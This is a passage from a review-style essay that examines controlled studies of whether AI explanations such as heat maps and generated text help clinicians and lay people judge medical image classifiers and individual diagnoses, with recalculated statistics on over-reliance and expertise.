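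This is good evidence against the view that explanations carry no information about unknown shortcuts, but it is less useful to a hospital. The detector learned from 70 flawed networks that all had the same shortcut as the flawed networks in the test, so the shortcut was known to whoever trained the detector. A hospital that could prepare 70 networks with a given flaw would already know what to look for. A more relevant question is whether a detector trained on networks that relied on stripes could also recognise a network that relied on a hospital's tag. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

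The result suggests letting people in experiments practise on labelled examples first. The detector was trained on such examples, while participants usually see the explanations of an unfamiliar model and have to guess what a sound model's explanations would look like. Chen and colleagues compare the training of their simulated participants to the practice phase of a study, in which people see examples with the right answers. Radiologists who first studied heat maps from several sound and several flawed networks might do better than the people who tested dog classifiers, provided that they could see the differences.

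### Doctors who recommend or reject

Only one of the experiments on judging whole models recruited doctors. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject classifiers. One set of classifiers distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students didn't. The classifiers were hypothetical. The researchers drew the highlighted areas with graphics software and told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate.

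Each participant saw four X-rays, supposedly from four different models. The highlighted area was either medically relevant or irrelevant. An "F-score" beside it, either very high or very low, showed how faithful the explanation was to the model. The score represents the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation would lead to roughly the same output as the model. Participants answered on a scale that the researchers converted to numbers from −2 for "reject" to 2 for "recommend".

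The doctors rated a model with a high F-score 1.81 points better if its highlighted area was relevant, which is sensible. They also rated a model with a low F-score 1.11 points better if its highlighted area was relevant, although the area should hardly have mattered in that case. One doctor said the heat map mattered more than any F-score, and others said they had checked whether the model used the right anatomy.

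This is direct evidence of the weakness in validation by recognition. Doctors credited explanations that agreed with their knowledge even when they had been told the explanations were unfaithful. Han and colleagues call this a cognitive bias, and it doesn't seem limited to doctors. In another task, the researchers taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from females, and the students then favoured relevant areas in much the same way.

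The doctors didn't ignore faithfulness completely, however. The relevance of the highlighted area made 0.7 points more difference to them when the F-score was high than when it was low, as one would hope. For models with a relevant area, a high F-score improved their ratings by 0.82 points, although this fell short of the strict significance threshold that the researchers used because they ran 36 tests. (They give the threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, and they count several results between the two values as significant. One of them is the doctors' 1.11 points.)

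Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but their data support this conclusion much less well. On the X-rays, the F-score made no significant difference to the students. The evidence comes mainly from the doctors, who were the lay people in the butterfly task and rated models with irrelevant areas 0.8 points higher when the F-score was high.

Because the models didn't exist, no recommendation was right or wrong. The experiment shows what influences doctors' recommendations, but not how often they would catch a flawed model or reject a sound one. A real evaluator would also see more than one image per model, and would rarely have a number beside the heat map for its faithfulness.

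None of these experiments gave medical experts real classifiers, some flawed and some sound, without telling them what the flaw might be. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' two experiments judged classifiers of dog breeds. Cardozo and colleagues did not test any participants, and Han and colleagues studied doctors without using any models. In the more recent studies by Gallée and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, medical experts saw real predictions but judged each one separately.

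### Why audits succeed more often

Prior suspicion explains part of the difference. Anyone who knew how the COVID-19 data had been collected had a reason to look outside the lungs. In the 2022 experiment, the only participants who rejected the flawed model had received both a warning and an explanation that could test for a named concept. But suspicion can't explain all of the difference, because Lapuschkin and colleagues apparently found the horse tag without suspecting a flaw beforehand.

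That discovery depended partly on how many images an auditor can look at. A fifth of the horse pictures had a tag. An auditor who examined the heat maps of four horse pictures chosen at random would have a 41% chance of seeing no tag (0.8⁴). With ten pictures, the chance would fall to 11%. If only one picture in 50 had a tag, she would need about 150 heat maps for a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor can spend a week on this or have a computer sort the maps first, while a participant in an experiment sees a few images that someone else has chosen.

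Auditors can also test what a heat map suggests. When a heat map suggested to Lapuschkin and colleagues that the tag mattered, they confirmed it by cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car. The participants in the experiments had to judge the model from the display alone. Their hesitation was reasonable, given how often the heat maps of sound networks also mark a tag. An experiment that let radiologists edit the images and rerun the model would be a fairer test of how explanations might help in practice. The prediction-only group would need the same editing tools, because otherwise a benefit from the tools could be mistaken for a benefit from the explanations.

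These advantages are real, and a hospital could give its own experts most of them. The last reason for the difference is that audits that find nothing are much less likely to become known. Suppose that 100 teams each audit a flawed classifier and that heat maps lead 10 of them to the flaw. If only those 10 publish, readers will see 10 successful audits and no failures. If the heat maps had led 90 teams to the flaw and only those teams published, readers would see more papers but still no failures.

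False alarms also go unreported. If an explanation highlights a tag on an image, and an auditor removes the tag and finds that the prediction doesn't change, she has learned that the model doesn't rely on the tag, but she has no shortcut to report. Published audits therefore can't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. They show that explanations can help people find a serious flaw, but not how often an expert who examined a classifier this way would find one.

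A few papers report failures alongside a success. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that they had missed the blue margins when they went through the heat maps by hand, but they did so in the paper introducing the method that found the margins. Alongside its positive finding about COVIDx, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that three other data sets of COVID-19 X-rays, all curated by medical professionals, contained no shortcut in sharpness or contrast. A paper about the three clean data sets alone seems less likely.

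## Controlled experiments in which clinicians check single diagnoses

After a hospital approves a classifier, clinicians must still decide whether to accept its diagnosis for each patient. Researchers have studied this task with more doctors and better controls than judgements of whole models. Several trials include a prediction-only condition, but their results are mixed on whether explanations improve decisions.

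### Heat maps, text and both together

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 medical students and doctors for *Fool Me Once?*, all of whom had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. An AI system suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used pilot studies to work out how many people they needed.

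Participants saw 20 of the X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order of condition. A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they described the location, size and severity of a finding much as a radiologist would. Participants believed they were using four AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. Across participants, each X-ray appeared equally often in every condition, so a few difficult images could not make one condition look worse than the others.

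Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. This over-reliance did not show in the overall average because, with a model that is right 70% of the time, a gain of about 3 points on the right suggestions is enough to cancel a loss of 7.3 points on the wrong ones.

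The researchers also wanted to know whether the content of an explanation mattered. Three experienced radiologists rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. If the AI's suggestion was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed to features that would be relevant to that suggestion. An explanation of a wrong suggestion could therefore score well, for instance by describing a cloudy area that really was on the X-ray but had another cause. The ratings measured neither faithfulness to the model nor how convincing the explanation was. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations of each type at the median rating and named the four possible combinations:

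| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |

Heat maps did harm when they were confusing or misleading. In those cases, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than they were without an explanation. When explanations were convincing or revealing, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than without an explanation. (Elsewhere the paper gives 4.3 points for what seems to be the same comparison.) They were also 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. The statistical model behind these figures treats both participants and X-rays as samples:

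log-odds of a correct answer = effects of AI correctness, explanation type and explanation rating + participant + X-ray

The last two terms account for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the X-rays. After correction for the number of tests, some differences were no longer significant, but the benefit of showing both kinds of explanation together remained.

When the explanation was text alone, its quality made less difference to what people did. When the AI was right and the text was poor, participants did 6.6 points better than with equally low-ranked heat maps, since they accepted the suggestion anyway. When the AI was wrong and the text was good, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the assertive or human-like tone of language may be responsible, which is plausible, but they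 didn't vary the tone. Participants liked the text, rating it highest for usefulness and on all five qualities in the closing questionnaire.

Combining text with a heat map helped in convincing and revealing cases, but nobody can identify those cases without knowing whether the AI is right. A hospital using the combined display would get all four kinds of case, and across all the X-rays in this trial the combined display was not significantly better than the suggestion alone. Participants also took longer with it, 43 seconds per X-ray instead of 36.

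### Explanations of a biased model

The wrong suggestions in that trial were ordinary classifier errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested models they had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, quotes Jabbour as saying that regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, although nobody had established that they do.

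The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. HealthDay (2023) reports that each of them read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two of the nine descriptions came without an AI prediction, to establish a baseline. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI predictions with explanations drawn on the image and 231 to see them without explanations, according to the medical news service MDedge.

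Predictions from a standard model, with explanations, raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points over the baseline. That gain combines the effect of the predictions with any effect of the explanations. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, whose own trial is described below, mention an earlier experiment, apparently this one, in which explanations added 1.5 points over AI without explanations.

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The explanations gave clinicians a fair chance to notice why. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they showed the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet clinicians who saw the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment might have missed a real benefit of a few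 points, but the explanations clearly didn't restore most of the lost accuracy.

This result is more worrying than a failure caused by bad heat maps, because the information was on the screen. Clinicians may have missed the problem because a highlighted bone shows the area the model used but not that the model was responding to bone density. They would have to work that out, connect bone density with age and realise that age was distorting the diagnosis.

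### Dermatologists and radiographers

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, designed their explanations to avoid this kind of guesswork. They point out that a dermatologist who finds a genuine sign of melanoma in a highlighted area will assume the AI used it, even if the area also contains a ruler or a surgeon's mark. Their system therefore explains each diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* gives the number of participating clinicians as 116.

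The trial measured accuracy, confidence and trust. Chanda and colleagues emphasise that doctors' confidence and trust were higher than with an ordinary AI system. Neither increase is desirable in itself, because doctors who become more confident in a wrong diagnosis are less likely to order the test that would correct it. Interpreting the result requires knowing how confidence changed separately for right and wrong predictions.

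A later eye-tracking study from the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in accuracy. The 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased cases and on healthy ones) was 2.8 points higher with explanations than with a standard AI system. If half the images were melanomas, that is a little under half an image per dermatologist. The gain was statistically significant and measured against unexplained predictions, so it is evidence in favour of explanations. But an average can't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or only followed it more often when it was right. They fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which suggests that they worked harder on those cases, but not that they diagnosed them correctly.

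Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. The 94 participants were 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 radiography students. Each was given three examinations at random from a set of 21 of arms, hands or shoulders, and judged whether anything was abnormal. They answered first without help, then with the AI's heat map, and finally with its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations (57%).

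| Participants' accuracy | No AI | After heat map | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heat map did not improve accuracy when the AI was right, and accuracy was slightly lower after it when the AI was wrong. Almost all the benefit came with the diagnosis itself. On examinations that showed an abnormality, average accuracy across the two groups fell from 66% to 58% after the heat map, a statistically significant drop, and then rose to 72% after the diagnosis.

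Students reported changing their minds in 23.5% of responses after the heat map and in 32.7% after the AI's diagnosis. Radiographers reported doing so in 14.3% and 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell 9.6 points from their starting level and radiographers' fell 4.3 points, so some of the changes replaced a correct answer with the AI's mistake.

However, the trial is weak evidence about explanations. Everyone saw the heat map before the diagnosis, so no group saw the diagnosis alone. Participants' accuracy started close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 43% of them took part on a mobile phone, where a fine fracture is easy to miss. A heat map without a prediction is also an unusual form of help, because it marks a place without showing whether the AI classified that place as normal.

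### Radiologists who gained from heat maps

The best evidence for heat maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The study randomly assigned 113 US radiologists, who had worked in the specialty for 13.5 years on average, to two groups. Both groups looked for lung lesions on the same 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Both saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion. One group also saw a heat map of the regions most relevant to the score. This trial was also preregistered.

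The radiologists with heat maps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those with the score alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the difference came entirely from lesion-free X-rays. Based on these averages, radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the lesion-free X-rays without heat maps and about 77% with them, or about four fewer false alarms per radiologist in 43 X-rays. That could spare some patients an unnecessary CT scan. Using the heat maps took no extra time.

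The AI's published scores imply that it was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. Radiologists with heat maps followed its correct predictions 82.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% in the other group. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7%. This second difference is based on five X-rays, and the paper gives no significance test for it. The heat maps may not have made radiologists worse at catching errors, but these results provide no evidence of improvement.

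Senoner and colleagues had predicted improvement on both counts, and they write in their discussion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. That was true in their other experiment, where 48 factory workers inspected circuit boards. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. It was not true of the radiologists, which matters because the usual reason for showing doctors explanations is to help them catch the AI's errors.

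Signal detection theory can be applied to the same group averages by counting a followed correct prediction as a hit and a followed wrong one as a false alarm. With heat maps, the radiologists were slightly better at telling right predictions from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.79 to 0.94) and considerably more willing to follow both (response bias moved from −0.20 to −0.45). Their diagnoses still improved, because the AI was usually right and they had been overruling it too often.

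*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whether explanations help experts predict the AI's output. The participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student. The AI detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays with about 90% accuracy.

Their explanations use a method called Bayesian Teaching, which chooses examples as a teacher might. It starts with the AI's answer for the new image and looks for training images that would lead a learner to the same answer:

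P(choosing the examples) ∝ P(learner reaches the AI's answer, given the examples) × P(examples)

The last term lets the designer prefer certain kinds of example. Here it required each set to contain one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and one false negative. The "learner" was a model with the same architecture as the AI, but trained on only those four images. The program tried 10,000 sets of four and chose from those that made the learner almost certain to give the AI's answer. Participants saw the four examples with their heat maps, then the new image with its heat map, and predicted the AI's decision.

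On average, the participants were right for 6 of 8 images, and nobody scored below 5. The AI was wrong on half of these images, so a resident who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the AI would agree would have scored 4. The participants had evidently learned something about the AI and weren't relying only on their own diagnoses.

It is less clear that the chosen examples taught them this. The heat map showed the AI's estimated probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and the AI diagnosed pneumothorax when enough pixels had a high enough probability. A resident could therefore predict that the AI would diagnose pneumothorax in a new image if its heat map was bright. This makes the heat map unusually faithful to how the AI decides, but it also nearly reveals the AI's answer. The trial had no group without explanations, and eight participants would have been too few to measure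 a modest difference between groups anyway.

*The Effect of AI Explanations on Medical Experts Detecting Misdiagnosis* (Aslan, 2024) is a short paper with preliminary results from an online experiment in which 202 medical experts had to detect an AI system's misdiagnosis. Feature attribution, the family of explanations that includes heat maps, worked best. The result is encouraging and the sample is large for the field, but interpreting the result also requires knowing how often the experts wrongly rejected correct diagnoses.

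### Why the results differ

Results on heat maps differ most between Senoner and colleagues' study of radiologists and a trial of 35 neurosurgeons included in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice should, if anything, have made the heat maps look more helpful than they were. In the 2026 dermatology trial that Zewe describes, clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone.

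**Model accuracy** explains part of the disagreement. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report an experiment with 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions for money. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Putting these changes and those of Senoner and colleagues' radiologists into the net-effect formula shows how the average would move with the accuracy of the model:

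| Model is right on | Radiologists with heat maps | Medical students with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of images | +8.0 points | +3.4 points |
| 70% of images | +4.7 points | +1.6 points |
| 50% of images | +1.4 points | −0.2 points |

The 8.0 points are larger than the 4.7 that Senoner and colleagues report because ordinary accuracy gives more weight to the 43 healthy X-rays than balanced accuracy does. The other rows assume that people would respond to each prediction the same way if the model erred more often, which is doubtful. Still, the same explanation can look very useful in one trial and useless in another because the researchers chose different shares of wrong predictions. Model accuracy can't fully explain the different results, because the radiologists' figures imply a clear gain from heat maps at 70% accuracy, where Kayser and colleagues found no significant overall difference.

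**The task**, a second possible explanation, may account for why heat maps helped factory workers catch more errors but didn't help Senoner and colleagues' radiologists find more lesions, since the workers also had a picture of a faultless product for comparison. It doesn't explain why the medical trials had different results. A heat map can show someone where to check for a lung lesion or a missing part on a circuit board. Kayser and colleagues' participants had to decide whether a cloudy area was pneumonia or something else, which a map of the area doesn't show. But heat maps didn't help Senoner and colleagues' radiologists even though lesions have a definite location. Kayser and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of nearly the same task by Tang and colleagues, in which maps of the suspected location did not improve the detection of lung nodules and masses on chest X-rays. They cite another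 study, by Gaube and colleagues, in which visual explanations did help physicians who were not specialists in the task.

**The quality of the explanations** matters within a trial, as Kayser and colleagues' ratings show, but a better explanation of a wrong prediction makes the error more persuasive. Clinicians need explanations that get visibly worse when the model is wrong. The heat maps that Jin and colleagues tested did not do this clearly enough to help clinicians judge an individual case. Giving more explanation doesn't reliably help either. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports that neither trust nor accuracy always improved when 28 clinicians were given increasing levels of explanation for breast cancer diagnoses.

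Explanation quality is hard to compare across trials because few of them measure it. *Painting the black box white* (2022) controlled it in a trial where 44 cardiology residents and specialists read electrocardiograms with advice that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations, 40% of which were wrong or partly irrelevant. But the advice and explanation were always shown together, so the trial can't show whether adding even a good explanation was better than giving the advice alone.

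How much clinicians already rely on the model seems to explain more than any of these. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists rejected more than a quarter of the correct predictions when they saw only a score. The score was awkward, since 85 out of 100 meant a suspected lesion. The model was right on 90% of the images, so anything that made the radiologists more willing to follow it was bound to help. The neurosurgeons had already gained 5 points from the prediction alone and had less left to gain. Explanations seem to have mainly increased agreement with the model among the radiologists, Khanna and colleagues' students and readers of Kayser and colleagues' text. Explanations with this effect help people who trust a good model too little and harm people who trust a poor one too much.

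That account is pieced together from trials with different designs, but a single trial could test it. Researchers could truthfully tell half the clinicians how accurate the model is before they start. If heat maps work mainly by increasing reliance on the model, they should help less when clinicians already know that it is right nine times out of ten.

### From one diagnosis to a verdict on the model

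If a trial showed that explanations help doctors catch wrong predictions, that would be a good reason to display the explanations in a clinic, but it would not establish that they help experts validate a model.

Catching wrong predictions isn't enough to validate a classifier. Senoner and colleagues' model was wrong on five X-rays, and a radiologist who caught all five would have learned that it makes mistakes, which she could already tell from its error rate. She would still have to find out whether the five images were simply difficult or had something in common, such as the type of scanner.

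A model that relies on a shortcut can be unsound even when every prediction shown is correct, so finding that a model is unsound doesn't require catching a wrong prediction either. In a trial of case checking, a doctor who agreed with all those correct predictions would get a perfect score, and the explanations would count as a success.

Jabbour and colleagues' experiment shows that checking a single diagnosis is very different from judging the model, even when the model's fault is systematic. A clinician who overruled the biased model for one elderly patient would have protected that patient. To judge the model, she would have had to notice the same error in other patients of that age and see what they had in common. She saw only six AI predictions, according to a summary on a US government website, PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), and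 she was always asked about the patient.

Folke and colleagues came closest to asking about the model. In the second part of their experiment, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and said whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They were more likely to do so when the AI was right, which Folke and colleagues call appropriate trust. But the AI had misdiagnosed half of the images shown, although it was right about 90% of the time overall, and participants could refuse certification just because they disagreed with the diagnosis. An expert who certified the AI for an image it had classified correctly using a shortcut would also count as showing appropriate trust. All participants saw heat maps in this part too, so the result can't show that explanations caused the difference.

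Kayser and colleagues did collect a simple judgement of the whole model, although this was not their main question. After the 80 X-rays, participants estimated how accurate each of the four supposed AI systems had been. On average, they rated the system with heat maps 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were the same classifier and equally accurate by design.

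## Experiments that compare people with different expertise

In Kayser and colleagues' study, written explanations persuaded participants even when the AI was wrong, although all of them had learned to read chest X-rays. People with less training might be even easier to persuade, and Finzel suggests that people with more training might need less explanation. To find out, researchers have to show the same kinds of explanation to people with different amounts of training.

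The largest such experiment is the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, who recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. It appeared in December 2025 as a preprint, which contains the full statistical tables, and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), gives the two main figures for lay people as about 13% and 21%, which match the preprint's 13.4 and 21.1 points.

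Each participant judged 12 images twice. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others saw a prediction explained by a heat map, three similar cases or a text from GPT-4V. In half of the eight groups, called "human-first", participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI's help. The "AI-first" groups saw the AI's suggestion from the start and then reconsidered their answers with it hidden. The study had 153 physicians, so each group had only about 19 on average.

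### Lay people judging moles

The lay people decided whether photographs of moles showed melanoma, after a short tutorial on the usual warning signs. Half the moles were melanomas. Xu and colleagues showed each person 12 images, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly 10 of them (83.3%).

With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of this came from benign moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which chance could easily explain. The AI reduced false alarms somewhat but hardly helped people find melanomas, even though missing a melanoma is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

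All three kinds of explanation increased both the gain from right predictions and the loss from wrong ones. Text increased them most:

| Lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.7 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column comes from the net-effect formula. For text, the formula gives 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. The results are within 0.1 points of the average improvements in the preprint.

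Text was therefore 2.9 points better than the prediction alone, but a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.102). There is somewhat stronger evidence that text made people more deferential. The gap between the effects of right and wrong predictions was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the prediction alone, a statistically significant difference of 11.3 points (p = 0.032). In a second analysis in the preprint, this difference was only 4.8 points (p = 0.035). Neither the larger gain from right predictions nor the larger loss from wrong ones was significant by itself. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so the estimates of the loss are especially rough.

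### How accurate the model has to be

Compared with the prediction alone, text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. Suppose these effects stayed the same for a model of any accuracy p. Text would then have the advantage whenever

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. The same assumption gives the following net effects compared with having no AI at all:

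| Model is right on | Prediction only | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of images | +6.3 points | +10.0 points |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

Lay people would be better off without the AI if it were right less than about 63% of the time when they see only its prediction, or about 61% when they also see text. Text loses its advantage over the prediction alone only at a lower accuracy, where both kinds of help already do harm. Zewe reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, says wrong predictions hurt lay people more than right ones helped them, and that lay people gained overall because the model was so good.

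These figures favour text on average accuracy for any model worth using, but the extra right answers and the extra errors may not matter equally. In 1,000 images, with an AI that is 83.3% accurate, text would lead to about 40 more right answers than the prediction alone when the AI is right, and about 11 more wrong answers when it is wrong. Text would be the worse choice if each extra error did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each extra right answer did good, which is conceivable if some of the errors lead someone to ignore a melanoma.

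The 58% is only a rough guide, because the effects may not stay the same and both differences are uncertain.

Lay people also had trouble telling good text explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was rated poorly, text raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than a heat map did. When the AI was wrong but the explanation was rated well, text lowered their accuracy by 12 points more than a heat map did. Kayser and colleagues saw much the same among people with medical training. According to Zewe, the lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

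How Xu and colleagues obtained the text may explain some of this. They asked GPT-4V to be brief and to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made the tone more confident. For lay readers, they also told it to follow the warning signs that the tutorial had just taught, so a wrong explanation would have sounded like a correct application of the lesson. A text that also listed the mole's reassuring features might mislead fewer people, but the trial didn't include one.

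### Physicians on a harder task

The primary care physicians had six years of experience on average. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin condition, most often one of four diseases that included Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. The AI's help raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 points. The gains for each display were:

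| Physicians saw | First diagnosis right | One of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar cases | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, which is true of these averages for the first diagnosis, but the 8.1-point advantage over text was not statistically significant. The preprint's main text gives p = 0.268 and its supplement gives 0.205, which better fits the reported confidence interval, from a 20.7-point disadvantage for text to a 4.4-point advantage. With so few physicians per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 18 points or more. When any of the three diagnoses counted, the physicians with heat maps did slightly better than those with the prediction alone.

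Text had the lowest average on both measures, so it may be less useful to physicians. When the AI was right, physicians gained 10 points less with text than with the prediction alone, and when it was wrong, they did 2.8 points better with text. Neither difference was significant. If both differences are real, text made physicians less willing to adopt the AI's diagnoses, the opposite of its effect on lay people.

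Zewe also says that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians. Their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw, but it was already low. If they were right on about 11.5% of those images to begin with, their accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if they had copied every wrong prediction. Lay people started at about 70%, and wrong predictions with text lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, a relative drop of about 30%. The same relative drop for clinicians would have been only 3.5 points, which a trial of this size could easily fail to detect.

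Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference when most answers are wrong anyway. Suppose a physician looks at a rash caused by Lyme disease and types "psoriasis", then changes her answer to atopic dermatitis because the AI suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed. The lay people's task, though, had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to a wrong prediction must have given up a right answer. Xu and colleagues could test the physicians' resilience more directly by counting how often they typed the AI's wrong diagnosis after seeing it.

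The physicians left much of the AI's correct advice unused. With its help, they listed the right disease first about 33% of the time and included it somewhere in their list about 60% of the time, while the AI alone was right 79% of the time. They probably often added the AI's diagnosis below their own. Such caution protects physicians when the AI is wrong but makes its correct predictions less useful.

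The clearest benefit of text for physicians was that their confidence better matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.494 with text and 0.084 without AI, a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with text than with the other displays, whereas lay people's matched worse with text. Physicians whose confidence reflects their accuracy can better judge when to refer a patient to a dermatologist. However, the p-value for the 0.494 correlation implies only about 26 data points, presumably one per physician. A correlation also doesn't show whether physicians were too confident overall, and their average confidence rose by 3.5 points with text.

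### Medical students on the physicians' task

Expertise is only one possible reason that the results differed between lay people and physicians. The two groups had different tasks, images and AI models, and GPT-4V was prompted to write for a different reader in each study. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies aren't directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students.

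Xu and colleagues called a participant "deferential" if they answered correctly only on images where the AI was also right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), after adjustment for other differences. It was also 7.3 points higher among people who said they knew less about skin disease. Xu and colleagues conclude that people with more expertise use AI more carefully.

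The direction is plausible, but the measure can't distinguish deference from ignorance. Each participant saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss all of those images about three times in four, and would then probably count as deferential. Students may have looked more deferential because they knew fewer of the answers. Deferential participants also did worse without AI (among lay people, 65.8% accuracy compared with 72.5% for the rest). This finding has the same problem, because people who know less will more often fail on the images that the AI gets wrong, whether or not they trust it.

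The preprint doesn't show resilience rising steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI makes the stronger claim that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The deferential share was 16 points lower among people with 10 to 20 years of medical experience than among those with one to three years. But it was only 4 points lower among those with 5 to 10 years and 3 points lower among those with more than 20, and neither of these differences was significant.

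General reasoning may matter as much as medical knowledge. Participants solved three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, such as how long 50 printers take to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. Among students and physicians combined, each additional puzzle solved was associated with a deferential share 4.4 points lower. Solving all three rather than none would correspond to a share about 13 points lower, twice the difference between students and physicians.

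Rainey and colleagues' X-ray trial is better evidence that trainees defer more, because all participants first answered without AI and had a reasonable chance of being right. When the AI was wrong, students lost more than twice as much accuracy as qualified radiographers. The trial didn't test text, so it can't show whether text is especially persuasive to students.

### Whose answer comes first

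In their abstract, Xu and colleagues say that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The concern is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

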